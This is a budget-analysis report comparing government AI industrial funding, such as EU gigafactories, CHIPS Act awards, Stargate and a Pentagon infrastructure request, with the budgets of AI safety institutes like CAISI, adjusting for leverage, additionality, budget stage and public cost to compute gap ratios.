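Under the current call, the public money buys computing time instead of paying for construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the consortium has to finance the site upfront but is guaranteed part of its later revenue. If the EU pays a market price, the consortium receives no subsidy in the usual sense, although the guaranteed income makes it easier to borrow. The purchase still counts in full as public cost, like any computing time a safety institute rents. If the €1 billion arrived in five equal payments, one at the end of each year of operation, it would be worth about €840 million on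 the day of signing, at a discount rate of 4 percent.

### A call with moving deadlines

EuroHPC JU opened the call for AI gigafactory consortia on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. The *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives a deadline of 4 February 2027 for medium-sized sites, so that member states can finish their budget procedures and commit their share. The deadline it gives for large sites is 3 December 2026, but El Derecho reports a further extension to 30 December.

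Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called the delay "very regrettable", according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said member states had asked for the extra time and that she hoped the projects could start within a year. The EU had earlier been expected to choose the sites by the end of 2025.

Virkkunen said the Commission had expected four or five proposals but received 77, covering 60 locations. Eighteen member states have since signed the agreement to buy computing time together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. But Fakti.bg reports that some bidders now doubt the business model, because few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models and most of the EU money isn't yet guaranteed.

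### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a government puts €1 billion into a programme and credits it with €10 billion of investment, including its own money. The leverage ratio is 10. If 60 percent of the investment would have happened anyway:

1. Without the programme, companies would have invested €6 billion.
2. With it, total investment is €10 billion, so the programme added €4 billion.
3. The government supplied €1 billion of that, so private investment rose by €3 billion.

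Each public euro therefore added €4 of investment, including the euro itself, instead of the €10 in the announcement. The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

| Share that would have happened anyway | Added investment | Change in private investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €10 billion | +€9 billion |
| 30% | €7 billion | +€6 billion |
| 60% | €4 billion | +€3 billion |
| 90% | €1 billion | €0 |
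| 95% | €0.5 billion | −€0.5 billion |

If 90 percent of the total would have been invested anyway, the programme adds only the government's own billion. Above that share, public money replaces some private money. The break-even share is 1 − 1 ÷ leverage ratio, so it falls from 90 percent at a ratio of 10 to 67 percent at a ratio of 3, like that of the gigafactories.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a programme, so estimates rely on indirect evidence such as timing. Private investors launched the €150 billion initiative on a Monday, the day before the Commission announced InvestAI. Their pledge might have depended on earlier talks with the Commission, but it can't have been a response to gigafactory money that nobody had yet offered in detail. Treating the €150 billion as a result of the €50 billion would give InvestAI a leverage ratio of 4 without any evidence that the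 public money caused the pledge.

The Commission has made a stronger claim for the smaller AI factories, saying that the €10 billion of EU and national support for them would "unlock over ten times more private investment". That implies more than €100 billion of private money and a leverage ratio above 11, nearly four times the ratio the Commission now expects from the gigafactories. The announcement includes no supporting calculation.

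The evidence on individual gigafactories is mixed. According to Lupa.cz, the Czech bidder České Radiokomunikace is already building the country's largest data centre near Prague and could expand it into a gigafactory if it wins. Only the expansion could be due to the award, because the company started the original building without it. Large international cloud companies may also be major customers of the new sites. If a cloud company would otherwise have rented space elsewhere in Europe, its contract moves investment between sites without adding to the total.

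The bidders' doubts support the opposite conclusion. If companies don't expect enough customers to justify a site, they probably wouldn't build it without guaranteed public purchases, so most of the private investment in a site that goes ahead would be due to the government. But the same doubts make it less likely that private investors will supply the full €20 billion.

### The Juncker plan

The EU had relied on a much higher leverage ratio before. In November 2014 the Commission, under Jean-Claude Juncker, announced a plan to generate €315 billion of investment in three years from €21 billion, made up of a €16 billion guarantee from the EU budget and €5 billion from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender.

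The Commission expected each euro to support about three euros of finance from the EIB and its investment fund, which gives €63 billion. It then expected each of those euros to help fund five euros of total project costs, which gives €315 billion. The resulting leverage ratio, which the Commission called a multiplier, was 15.

The ratio also depended on what counted as public money. The EU built up a reserve of €8 billion to cover possible losses on its €16 billion guarantee, and €5 billion of that reserve came from existing research and infrastructure programmes. Counting the reserve instead of the guarantee would reduce the public money to €13 billion and raise the ratio to 24. A government can therefore report a higher ratio without attracting any more investment.

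By July 2018 the Commission reported that approved projects should lead to €335 billion of investment, above its target. In a January 2019 special report, the European Court of Auditors found that the fund had helped to finance substantial additional investment, but that the reported multiplier was overstated in some cases. Some of the fund's support had replaced other EIB lending or EU finance, and some projects could have found money elsewhere.

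Even if every project is real, a multiplier is inflated when a guarantee replaces lending that would have happened anyway. Suppose the EIB would have lent €100 million to a €500 million wind farm without the new guarantee, but makes the loan under it instead. The fund can then report €500 million of investment, although the wind farm, its cost and its lender are unchanged. Totals can also count the same money twice. If two EU programmes support one project and each reports its full cost, their combined total is twice the amount invested.

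The auditors recommended better estimates of the investment the fund had attracted and better checks on whether projects could have used other finance. They didn't replace the multiplier of 15 with a corrected one, so their report doesn't show how much of the €335 billion was additional.

In their published replies, the Commission and the EIB defended the fund, saying that its steering board had approved the method for calculating the multiplier and that the law creating the fund had its own definition of additionality. A project qualified if it addressed a market failure or weak investment and the EIB or existing EU programmes could not have supported it in the same period, or to the same extent, without the guarantee. That definition compares the fund mainly with other public finance. An economist would also ask what private lenders would have done without the fund.

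In the fund's defense, a public loan can make a difference even when another lender is available. A company that could borrow from a bank for seven years may build a larger plant, or build it sooner, if the EIB lends for fifteen. But only the larger size or earlier start would then be additional, not the whole plant.

### Stargate and France's €109 billion

The largest AI totals can contain little or no money from the government that announces them. In January 2025 President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in US data centres over four years. The total contained no federal grants or loans. The initial investors were the AI company OpenAI, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment company funded partly by the government of Abu Dhabi.

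The average of $125 billion a year is 12,500 times CAISI's $10 million. If that ratio is meant to compare federal spending, none of the $500 billion should be counted.

France's total also came almost entirely from outside the state budget. President Emmanuel Macron announced that €109 billion would go into French AI "in the coming years" and called it the equivalent of Stargate, according to Science|Business. The largest pledges were €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment company. Bpifrance, France's state investment bank, planned up to €10 billion of AI investment around the same time. Even if the €109 billion included all of that €10 billion, 91 percent would come from elsewhere. Macron didn't specify a period, so we can't calculate an annual average.

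The French and EU totals should not be added together either. Investors announced them in the same few days, and one data centre in France could count toward both the French €109 billion and the €150 billion European pledge.

Both governments offered help that the totals did not include. Trump promised to use emergency powers to speed up electricity supply, and local authorities in Abilene, Texas, gave Stargate's first site a property-tax reduction. France identified 35 sites suitable for data centres, and its state-owned electricity company, EDF, offered some of its land with grid connections.

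Some of this support has a measurable public cost. If a government leases land worth €20 million a year to a data-centre company for €5 million, the company saves €15 million a year. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 4 percent, those savings have a present value of about €122 million. A full-price lease has no such cost, even if the land is scarce and the company values it highly.

Faster permits and priority grid connections are harder to measure. The government may spend little more than staff time on them, while most of the burden falls on factories or housing projects that have to wait longer for electricity. For a company, getting power a year earlier could be worth more than a grant. A budget comparison will miss this support, so it is better to describe it separately than to invent a price for it.

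### When private money belongs in the comparison

Private money, such as Stargate's, should count in full when a total is used to estimate how much AI capacity will exist. A model trained in a private data centre can be as capable as one trained on a public supercomputer, and a safety institute may have to test both.

Headline totals are still a poor measure of capacity. They include pledges that companies may never carry out, and they leave out data centres built without a government announcement. Direct figures for capacity are better where they are available. The gigafactory contracts require the equivalent of at least 220,000 Nvidia H100 chips across all seven sites in the first phase, and 600,000 after the second. The EU has firmly committed money to the first phase but not the second, so its existing commitments support a minimum of 37 percent of the full plan.

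If private investment counts on the industrial side, AI companies' own safety research should count on the safety side.

A comparison of what governments chose to fund should exclude private money. Suppose two governments each spend €1 billion on AI and €10 million on a safety institute in the same year. One builds a public supercomputer, while the other supports private data centres and expects companies to add €9 billion. Both spend 100 times as much public money on AI as on safety, but with headline totals the ratio is 100 for the first and 1,000 for the second. The higher ratio doesn't mean the second government valued safety less, and it would fall if the companies cancelled their plans, even though the government's budget hadn't changed.

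Leaving private money out altogether can understate what a policy achieves, because governments use guarantees and subsidies to get companies to invest more. The right measure of that effect is additional investment, the amount that would not have happened without the policy. For the €30 billion gigafactory programme, additional investment would be €21 billion if 30 percent of the total would have happened anyway, and €12 billion if 60 percent would have. After subtracting the €10 billion of public money, private investment would rise by €11 billion in the first case and €2 billion in the second.

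## How much of an announced total has been approved and spent?

Even the public part of an announced total may never be spent. A legislature can refuse to approve the money, a company can drop its project, and a new government can cancel the programme. Some cancelled money is later announced again as new.

### The Pentagon's $46 billion

The US Defense Department has requested $46 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI infrastructure that the government would own. The Russian state news agency gives a breakdown from the Pentagon's budget documents in RIA Novosti's *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*:

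- $29.5 billion for supercomputers and AI chips
- $12.3 billion to build and modernise data centres
- $4.2 billion for related equipment, such as modular data centres and cabling

News reports sometimes give only the first item. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal initiative", which is 36 percent less than the full $46 billion.

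The $46 billion request is about 1,640 times CAISI's request of $28.0 million. Both are for fiscal 2027, but they depend on different laws. CAISI's money would come from the regular annual bill for Commerce, Justice and Science. The $46 billion is part of a $350 billion defence package that the administration wants Congress to pass through budget reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority, bypassing the filibuster, as MeriTalk explains.

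Republicans had doubts about the package from the start. In June 2026 Senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, who lead on defence spending and overall appropriations respectively, questioned whether it could pass (Insinna, 2026, *'Not an option'*). In July House Republicans proposed a smaller package with $60 billion for defence. The House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*).

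The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which left Republicans a few weeks to pass the package. President Trump urged them to pass it immediately. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it an "open question" whether he had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). By early December the effort appeared to have reached a dead end (Defense Daily, *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*).

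The Senate's regular defence bill takes over nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion request, but most of that goes to weapons. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. That leaves about $13 billion, so the bill can include at most 29 percent of the $46 billion requested for AI. It may include none, since MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no money for government-owned AI infrastructure.

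The bill puts $92.0 billion more than the President requested into munitions, drones and other priorities, but its total is $25 million below his request for the same accounts, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee must therefore have cut about $92 billion from other parts of the request. Paying for AI infrastructure would require further cuts or a higher total.

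The Senate bill is not law either. When the committee released it in November, its chair, Collins, had not announced a date to debate it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved its own defence bill by 34 votes to 27 and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports. Neither chamber had passed its bill by late November. Chris Coons, the senator likely to chair the defence subcommittee in the new Congress, did not expect a final bill until 2027, according to VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons*.

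The ratio could still end up almost anywhere between zero and several thousand. The middle row of the table is for the case where Congress passes the $60 billion House plan and AI infrastructure keeps its share of the original package.

| AI infrastructure money | Ratio if CAISI gets $28 million | Ratio if CAISI gets $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $46 billion (full request) | 1,643 | 4,600 |
| $7.9 billion (share of the House plan) | 282 | 789 |
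| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The outcome in the table's bottom row looked the most likely in early December. CAISI's increase was also in doubt, because a stopgap at 2026 levels would keep its budget at about $10 million a year. The Senate committee points out that a stopgap does not extend programmes funded through reconciliation, so it would not provide any of the $46 billion.

A ratio of zero would mean only that this particular request had failed, not that the Pentagon had stopped buying AI. RIA Novosti lists another $2.4 billion for classified AI programmes and $500 million for using AI in military operations.

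### A one-time purchase

If Congress did provide the $46 billion through reconciliation, it would be one-time funding for assets that last for years, not the Pentagon's annual spending on AI infrastructure. CAISI's $28 million would mostly pay for staff and testing, so CAISI would need a similar sum again in 2028.

The equivalent annual cost makes the two more comparable. Suppose the computers and related equipment last six years, the data centres last 30 and the discount rate is 3.5 percent:

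1. The $33.7 billion for computers and equipment costs $6.3 billion a year.
2. The $12.3 billion for data centres costs $0.7 billion a year.
3. Together they cost $7.0 billion a year, or 250 times CAISI's $28 million.

Running costs would raise the ratio again, and the Pentagon would have to find that money in later budgets.

According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon argues that reconciliation gives it more flexibility to make large one-time investments. The Senate committee objects that companies need predictable annual funding before they will expand production. That objection is strongest for munitions, which the Pentagon has to keep buying, and weaker for a data centre, which the government buys once, although the chips inside will need replacing.

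The committee also objects that the money is spent slowly. The July 2025 law that raised the chip tax credit also gave the Pentagon roughly $150 billion through reconciliation. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. At that pace, it would commit about $23 billion of the $46 billion in the first year and pay out less. But the 2025 law gave the Pentagon until September 2029 to commit the money, so slow spending doesn't mean the money is lost.

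### CHIPS awards

The CHIPS Act is different because Congress appropriated its $52.7 billion at the start. The uncertainty is about how much each company receives and when.

The Commerce Department usually announced an award twice, first when it signed a non-binding preliminary agreement and again when it made a final award, after examining the company's plans and negotiating with the company. Its announcements for the four largest recipients show how much an award could change between the two stages. All amounts are maximums, in billions of dollars.

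| Company | Preliminary grant | Final grant | Preliminary loans | Final loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 8.5 | 7.9 | 11.0 | 0 |
| TSMC | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Samsung | 6.4 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Micron | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Total | 27.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 | 5.0 |

The combined total of grants and loans fell 40 percent, from $51.1 billion to $30.4 billion. The public cost fell far less because most of the reduction was in loans. If loans are counted at the budget office's 3.1 percent subsidy rate, the cost fell 10 percent, from $28.3 billion to $25.6 billion.

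The companies' own plans explain some of the changes. Samsung reduced its planned investment in Texas from more than $40 billion to about $37 billion and received a smaller grant. Intel chose not to take the loans. Its grant also shrank after it won the separate award of about $3 billion for defence chips, but with that award its total direct funding from the CHIPS Act rose.

Some preliminary agreements never became awards. Microchip Technology had a preliminary agreement for $162 million but paused its talks with the department in late 2024. Wolfspeed, a maker of power chips, had one for up to $750 million but filed for bankruptcy in June 2025 without a final award. A list of announcements would still include both sums.

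By GAO's count, Commerce had awarded $30.9 billion in direct funding by July 2025, or 79 percent of the $39 billion that Congress provided for factories. An award is a commitment to pay. Commerce normally pays in instalments as companies reach agreed construction and production milestones, so payments come much later. TSMC said it had received $1.5 billion by the end of 2024, or 23 percent of its grant. Intel had received $2.2 billion, or 28 percent of its grant, when it renegotiated its award in August 2025.

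When Intel's factory grant was renegotiated, the government dropped the milestones in return for shares and paid the remaining $5.7 billion within days. Outlays on the grant rose from $2.2 billion to $7.9 billion without any matching progress on the factories. An outlay therefore doesn't show that the government has received what it originally wanted.

In August 2025 Commerce also moved to take back up to $7.4 billion in research funding that the previous administration had promised to Natcast, a non-profit created to run a national semiconductor research centre. This did not cancel the appropriation, so Commerce could use the money for other chip research. Subtracting it from federal support for chips would be premature, and counting both the Natcast promise and any award that replaces it would count the same money twice.

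### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 the UK's Conservative government chose Edinburgh University to host a national supercomputer costing about £800 million. The Labour government elected in July 2024 cancelled the plan a month later, together with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, the public computing network that UK AISI can also use. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the £1.3 billion without setting aside money for it. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

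In June 2025 the same Labour government revived much of what it had cancelled less than a year earlier. It promised Edinburgh a supercomputer costing up to £750 million. It also planned a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource as part of more than £2 billion for its AI plan, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review*.

Adding the 2023 and 2025 announcements together would give £1.55 billion for one machine, even though the first plan was cancelled in 2024. The 2025 promise adds £750 million to what remained after the cancellation, but it is £50 million less than the 2023 announcement, before adjusting for inflation.

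The 2025 promise is firmer than the earlier one because it came in a Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. But the promise is for "up to" £750 million, so that figure is a maximum, and the final cost will depend on the contracts. Most of the payments will probably come when the supplier delivers the hardware. UK AISI's £240 million comes from the same review, so the comparison is at least between sums at the same stage. The £750 million, which covers this machine alone, is 3.1 times as large.

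### The EU's investment targets

Some AI totals are never budgeted because they are targets for combined investment by governments and companies. In 2018 the European Commission called for at least €20 billion of public and private AI investment in the EU by the end of 2020, and then more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. It promised about €1.5 billion of its own for 2018–2020, and later planned €1 billion a year for 2021–2027.

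The Commission's contribution was about 5 percent of the later annual target. The rest had to come from member states and companies, whose budgets the Commission doesn't control.

The European Court of Auditors examined these plans in a special report published in May 2024. It found that the Commission had increased its spending on AI research as planned, but had not attracted much more private co-financing. The targets were too vague and had not changed since 2018, and the Commission had not specified how much each member state should contribute. The auditors also found that the gap between US and EU investment in AI had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, leaving the EU over €10 billion behind.

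They also criticised the Commission for lacking a reliable system to monitor how well its AI investments performed, and for doing too little to check whether companies and researchers used what the funded projects produced. Meeting a spending target is therefore weak evidence that the money strengthened Europe's AI industry. Similarly, a safety institute's fully spent budget doesn't show that its tests found anything useful.

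The audit supports comparing safety budgets with the Commission's own €1 billion a year instead of the €20 billion target. The €1 billion was a planned contribution from an identifiable public budget, while the target can be missed without anyone cancelling a programme or breaking a contract.

### Comparing sums at the same stage

Requests should therefore be compared with requests, appropriations with appropriations, and outlays with outlays. If one side has no figure at that stage, the comparison should wait or be clearly labeled. In early December 2026, the $46 billion could fairly be compared with CAISI's $28 million because both were amounts the administration wanted. Dividing the $46 billion by CAISI's $10 million for 2026 would give 4,600, but that ratio compares money Congress hasn't provided with money it has.

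Budget requests show an administration's priorities, although the administration may ask for more than it expects to get. Appropriations are the amounts the legislature agreed to fund, and are usually the best basis for comparing public commitments. Outlays are the amounts the government has paid, and are more useful when totaled over several years, with the same years used for both sides of the comparison.

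The stages also differ between countries. A UK Spending Review is firmer than a US budget request but less final than a US appropriation, because Parliament still votes on the money each year.

### Does a safety institute spend its budget?

Using an institute's appropriation to estimate its spending assumes that the two are close. They usually should be if the institute spends most of its money on salaries, because salaries and rent are due even when a project is late. Managers also have a reason to spend the whole budget, since underspending can lead to a cut.

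The closest published evidence is NIST's record for all its AI work, which includes CAISI. NIST committed 75 percent of its 2025 appropriation and planned to commit 125 percent of its 2026 appropriation. Actual and planned commitments for the two years total $108.2 million, or 101 percent of the $107.0 million appropriated.

The claim therefore fails for 2025 but holds for the two years combined if NIST carried out its 2026 plan. The figures are commitments, so the payments could still come later. They also don't show how much of the 2025 underspend was CAISI's. A federal hiring freeze covered most of that year, which would have limited spending on new staff. UK AISI's published figures are budgets set in advance, so they can't be used to test the claim.

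Using a safety budget's appropriation instead of its actual spending changes the ratio of AI investment to safety funding much less than the choice between announced, approved and spent investment does. If CAISI had spent only 75 percent of a $10 million appropriation, using the amount spent would raise the ratio by a third. Replacing Intel's full factory grant with the amount it had received before the renegotiation divides the ratio by 3.6.

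## How large is the gap once both sides are on an equivalent basis?

The corrections for time, credit, private money and tax breaks fit into one formula:

G = (Σ (Aᵢ × cᵢ ÷ nᵢ) + T) ÷ S

- G is the gap ratio.
- Aᵢ is the announced amount of component i, such as a grant programme or a group of loans. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every component.
- cᵢ is the public-cost share, the part of that amount the public ends up paying. It is 1 for a grant, the subsidy rate for a loan or guarantee, and 0 for private money.
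- nᵢ is the number of years the component covers.
- T is the annual tax expenditure.
- S is the safety institute's annual budget.

All the sums must use the same currency, price basis and budget stage. If an industrial component includes money for the safety institute, that money must be subtracted from Aᵢ first.

Suppose a government announces a five-year, $100 billion AI plan made up of $10 billion in grants, $20 billion in loans with a subsidy rate of 3.1 percent, and $70 billion from companies. A tax credit costs another $1 billion a year, and the safety institute has an annual budget of $10 million.

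1. The grants cost 10 × 1 ÷ 5 = $2 billion a year.
2. The loans cost 20 × 0.031 ÷ 5 = $0.124 billion a year.
3. The private money costs 70 × 0 ÷ 5 = $0.
4. With the tax credit, the total is $3.124 billion a year.
5. Dividing by $10 million gives a ratio of 312.

The headline ratio would be 10,000. Almost a third of the annual cost comes from the tax credit, which the headline total left out.

The public-cost share can be negative. It would be about −0.011 for the first two CHIPS loans, on which the US government seems to expect a small gain. It is close to 0 for shares bought at a fair price. For a supercomputer that outlasts its budget period, the equivalent annual cost replaces Aᵢ × cᵢ ÷ nᵢ.

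### From 50,000 to zero

Stargate's announced $500 billion is 50,000 times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. None of Stargate's money is federal, so the ratio falls to 0 when only public cost is counted.

The federal government has put no money into Stargate, but it does spend on other AI programmes, and a useful US ratio has to start from those. The calculation below is for fiscal 2026, the latest year for which Congress has set CAISI's funding, and uses a safety budget of $10 million.

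### Federal AI research

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) coordinates computing research across US agencies and adds up what they spend on AI. Its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) separates spending on programmes mainly about AI from the AI portion of spending on other programmes, such as those on robotics or large-scale data. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

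| Fiscal year | Stage | Mainly AI | AI within other programmes | Total | Divided by $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Actual budget authority | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 | 391 |
| 2025 | Estimate from enacted appropriations | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 | 419 |
| 2026 | President's request | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 | 282 |

NITRD's 2025 estimate gives a ratio of 419. It is a better stand-in for 2026 than NITRD's 2026 figure, because that figure is a request and CAISI's $10 million is an appropriation. The President wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's computing research by 57 percent in 2026, but Congress kept the foundation's overall budget roughly level. NITRD warns that its 2026 numbers may not match final spending.

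A large part of that estimate depends on how agencies define AI research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) attributes 40.3 percent of its large-scale data research to AI in 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request. Its shares for several other categories are also constant, which suggests that NIH applies a fixed percentage instead of counting projects. The data research alone adds $533 million to the 2025 total and raises the ratio by 53.

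People often quote a lower figure of $3.3 billion. An older NITRD series for "nondefense" AI research gives $3,316.1 million for fiscal 2025, which would make the ratio 332. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes roughly the same sum as money the government "invested" in 2025, although NITRD labels it a request. The confusion makes little difference here, because removing the Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA, from the newer 2025 estimate leaves $3,336.8 million, less than 1 percent more than the request. The match may be partly luck, because a chart of the older series also lists several defence offices.

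CSIS compares the $3.3 billion with the $32 billion that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 as the target for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2026. If Congress had followed that advice and left CAISI's budget unchanged, research funding alone would be 3,200 times CAISI's budget.

### The period of the $5 billion

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the sum as "Federal commitments" but gives no period. The best evidence comes from what individual agencies said at the launch, reported in a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026):

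- The Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027.
- The Energy Department is putting over $250 million into research awards. The largest award is $60 million over three years.
- NASA's administrator estimated that it would contribute over $100 million "over the next few years".

Together these come to about $1.85 billion. If all of it is part of the announced total, at least $3.15 billion has no stated timetable. The defence money alone covers two fiscal years and some awards last three, so the full $5 billion can't be a one-year sum. Two years is the shortest reasonable period and five a cautious upper limit. For the Genesis money alone, the ratio is then 250 if the money is spread over two years, 167 over three or 100 over five, compared with 500 if the whole sum is divided by $10 million.

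AIP puts the largest award at about a fifth of the total funding for the 278 projects selected on the day of the announcement, which implies a total of roughly $300 million, or 6 percent of the $5 billion. The Energy Department seems to have already announced this money. According to GovConWire, a trade news site, the department invited applications for $293 million in March 2026, and the projects come from that competition. Adding the March call to the July awards would count the same money twice.

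The $5 billion may also include things agencies had already paid for. The White House lists scientific datasets and research facilities among the contributions, along with awards and funding opportunities. Using an existing dataset costs the public little, so its public-cost share would be close to 0. The White House doesn't say how much of the total is existing assets, and the calculation below counts the full amount in its high case.

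Private contributions are easier to handle because the Energy Department reports them separately. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million from partners, including computing credits, access to AI models and direct funding. Google's share includes $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits, according to AIP. All of these contributions have a public-cost share of 0. The Energy Department's $1 billion partnership with Japan is harder to classify because any American contribution could already be included in the $5 billion.

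Even the federal money may overlap with the research budget. Kovac reports that it will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps public notes on supercomputing projects, calls the mission a "redirection" of Energy Department resources and writes that it began without additional funding. Adding the $5 billion to the NITRD total counts it twice if agencies relabel AI research they were already doing, but AI spending rises if they take the money from non-AI research. The low case therefore adds nothing for Genesis, and the high case spreads the full $5 billion over two years, adding $2.5 billion a year.

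The July 2025 law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and its nuclear security agency $115 million for AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NITRD's notes on extra funding for 2025 mention defence, wireless research and drug regulation, but not energy, so its total probably omits this $265 million. Counting it all in a single year would add about 27 to the ratio.

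### Adding support for chip factories

The simplest broad comparison is to divide the CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion by five years, which gives $10.54 billion a year, or 1,054 times the annual safety budget. But Congress provided only $7.15 billion in fiscal 2026, or 715 times the safety budget. The fiscal 2026 figure is the better choice because the rest of the calculation is for one year.

The loans do not need to be added separately, because the Commerce Department pays their cost out of the appropriation, which is already counted. Adding the $5.5 billion of awarded loans at face value over five years would raise the ratio by 110. Adding just their cost, at the budget office's rate of 3.1 percent, would raise it by 3.

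The appropriation doesn't include the section 48D tax credit for chip factories, which the Treasury expects to cost $4.08 billion in 2026. The low case below counts 59 percent of both kinds of chip support, which is the share of CHIPS award money for leading-edge logic chips, and the high case counts all of it. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Component, fiscal 2026 | Narrow, low | Narrow, high | Broad, low | Broad, high |
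|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research (2025 level) | 3,337 | 4,191 | 3,337 | 4,191 |
| Genesis Mission | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| CHIPS appropriation | not counted | not counted | 4,219 | 7,150 |
| Section 48D | not counted | not counted | 2,407 | 4,080 |
| Total | 3,337 | 6,691 | 9,963 | 17,921 |
| Divided by $10 million | 334 | 669 | 996 | 1,792 |

Only the high cases include defence research. CAISI's own $10 million is presumably part of NIST's AI research in the NITRD table, and removing it would lower each ratio by 1.

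The table excludes the Pentagon's request for $46 billion of AI infrastructure because Congress has not provided the money. It also excludes state tax exemptions for data centres because CAISI's budget is federal.

The federal government spends about 330 to 1,800 times as much on AI and related industries as on CAISI. Even the higher figure is 28 times smaller than the Stargate ratio of 50,000.

### Are chip subsidies AI spending?

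Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to bring chip manufacturing back to the US. The Commerce Department also offered money to companies that have little to do with AI, such as Microchip Technology, which mostly makes simpler chips for cars and appliances. Even leading-edge factories produce phone processors alongside AI chips, so the 59 percent share for leading-edge logic overestimates what goes to AI. But AI processors need a lot of memory, and that share leaves out memory makers such as Micron, the third-largest recipient.

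There is still a good argument for counting some chip support, because training and running large models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and a country that can't make or buy them can't build much AI capacity. Some governments also announce chip and AI funding together, as Japan did with its ¥10 trillion plan. If a headline total includes chips, a conversion that removes them covers less than the government announced.

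NITRD classifies research by purpose, so work on chips designed to run neural networks counts as AI research, while general work on brain-inspired computing goes under another heading. Agencies counted only $2.3 million, or 0.2 percent, of the $1,071.3 million requested for electronics research in 2026 as also being AI research. That figure understates the overlap, because chips designed for AI are already in the main AI category. Still, applying this kind of test to the CHIPS Act would remove almost all of its funding from the AI total.

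NITRD puts spending on large computing systems and their applications at $1,894.1 million in 2025 and attributes $230.0 million of it, or 12 percent, to AI. Many of these supercomputers can also train AI models. Counting the other 88 percent would add $1,664 million and raise the research ratio from 419 to 586.

A factory also lasts longer than the law that subsidises it. Spreading the $39 billion for factories over an assumed working life of 20 years, at a 3.5 percent discount rate, gives a cost of $2.7 billion a year, compared with $7.8 billion if it is divided evenly over five years. A 20-year life is reasonable for the buildings, but the equipment inside wears out or becomes outdated sooner.

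It is fairest to publish the research figure and the chip figure separately. The narrow result covers what Washington spends on developing AI. The broad result adds its spending on the chip industry that supplies AI, and should be labeled "AI and chips".

### Which assumption moves the US result most

A middle case counts all federal AI research, no separate Genesis money and 59 percent of chip support. It comes to $10.8 billion a year, and the ratio is 1,082. Each row below changes only one assumption to show how much it matters.

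| Change to the middle case | Ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1,082 |
| Count no chip support | 419 |
| Count all chip support | 1,542 |
| Add Genesis as new money over two years | 1,332 |
| Add Genesis as new money over five years | 1,182 |
| Leave out defence research | 996 |
| Use the CHIPS Act's five-year average | 1,282 |
| Use section 48D's average for 2026–2030 | 1,331 |
| Count CAISI's budget as $15 million | 721 |

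Of the industrial choices in the table, the share of chip support counted matters most. Raising it from zero to 100% changes the ratio by 1,123, more than four times the effect of any other. The much-discussed $5 billion for Genesis changes the ratio by at most 250.

The two rows with longer averages shouldn't be added together, because the CHIPS average covers 2022 to 2026 and the tax credit average covers 2026 to 2030. Their sum would not match spending in any year.

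A broader definition of safety spending could affect the ratio even more than chips do. NITRD's AI category includes research on AI security and on standards and evaluation, but NITRD doesn't report how much of it concerns safety. If 1 percent of the category's $4,191 million did, moving that $42 million to the safety side would leave $4,149 million of industrial research against $52 million of safety work, a ratio of 80 instead of 419. Because CAISI's budget is only about $10 million, the same $42 million change to the industrial side alone would move the ratio by only about 1 percent.

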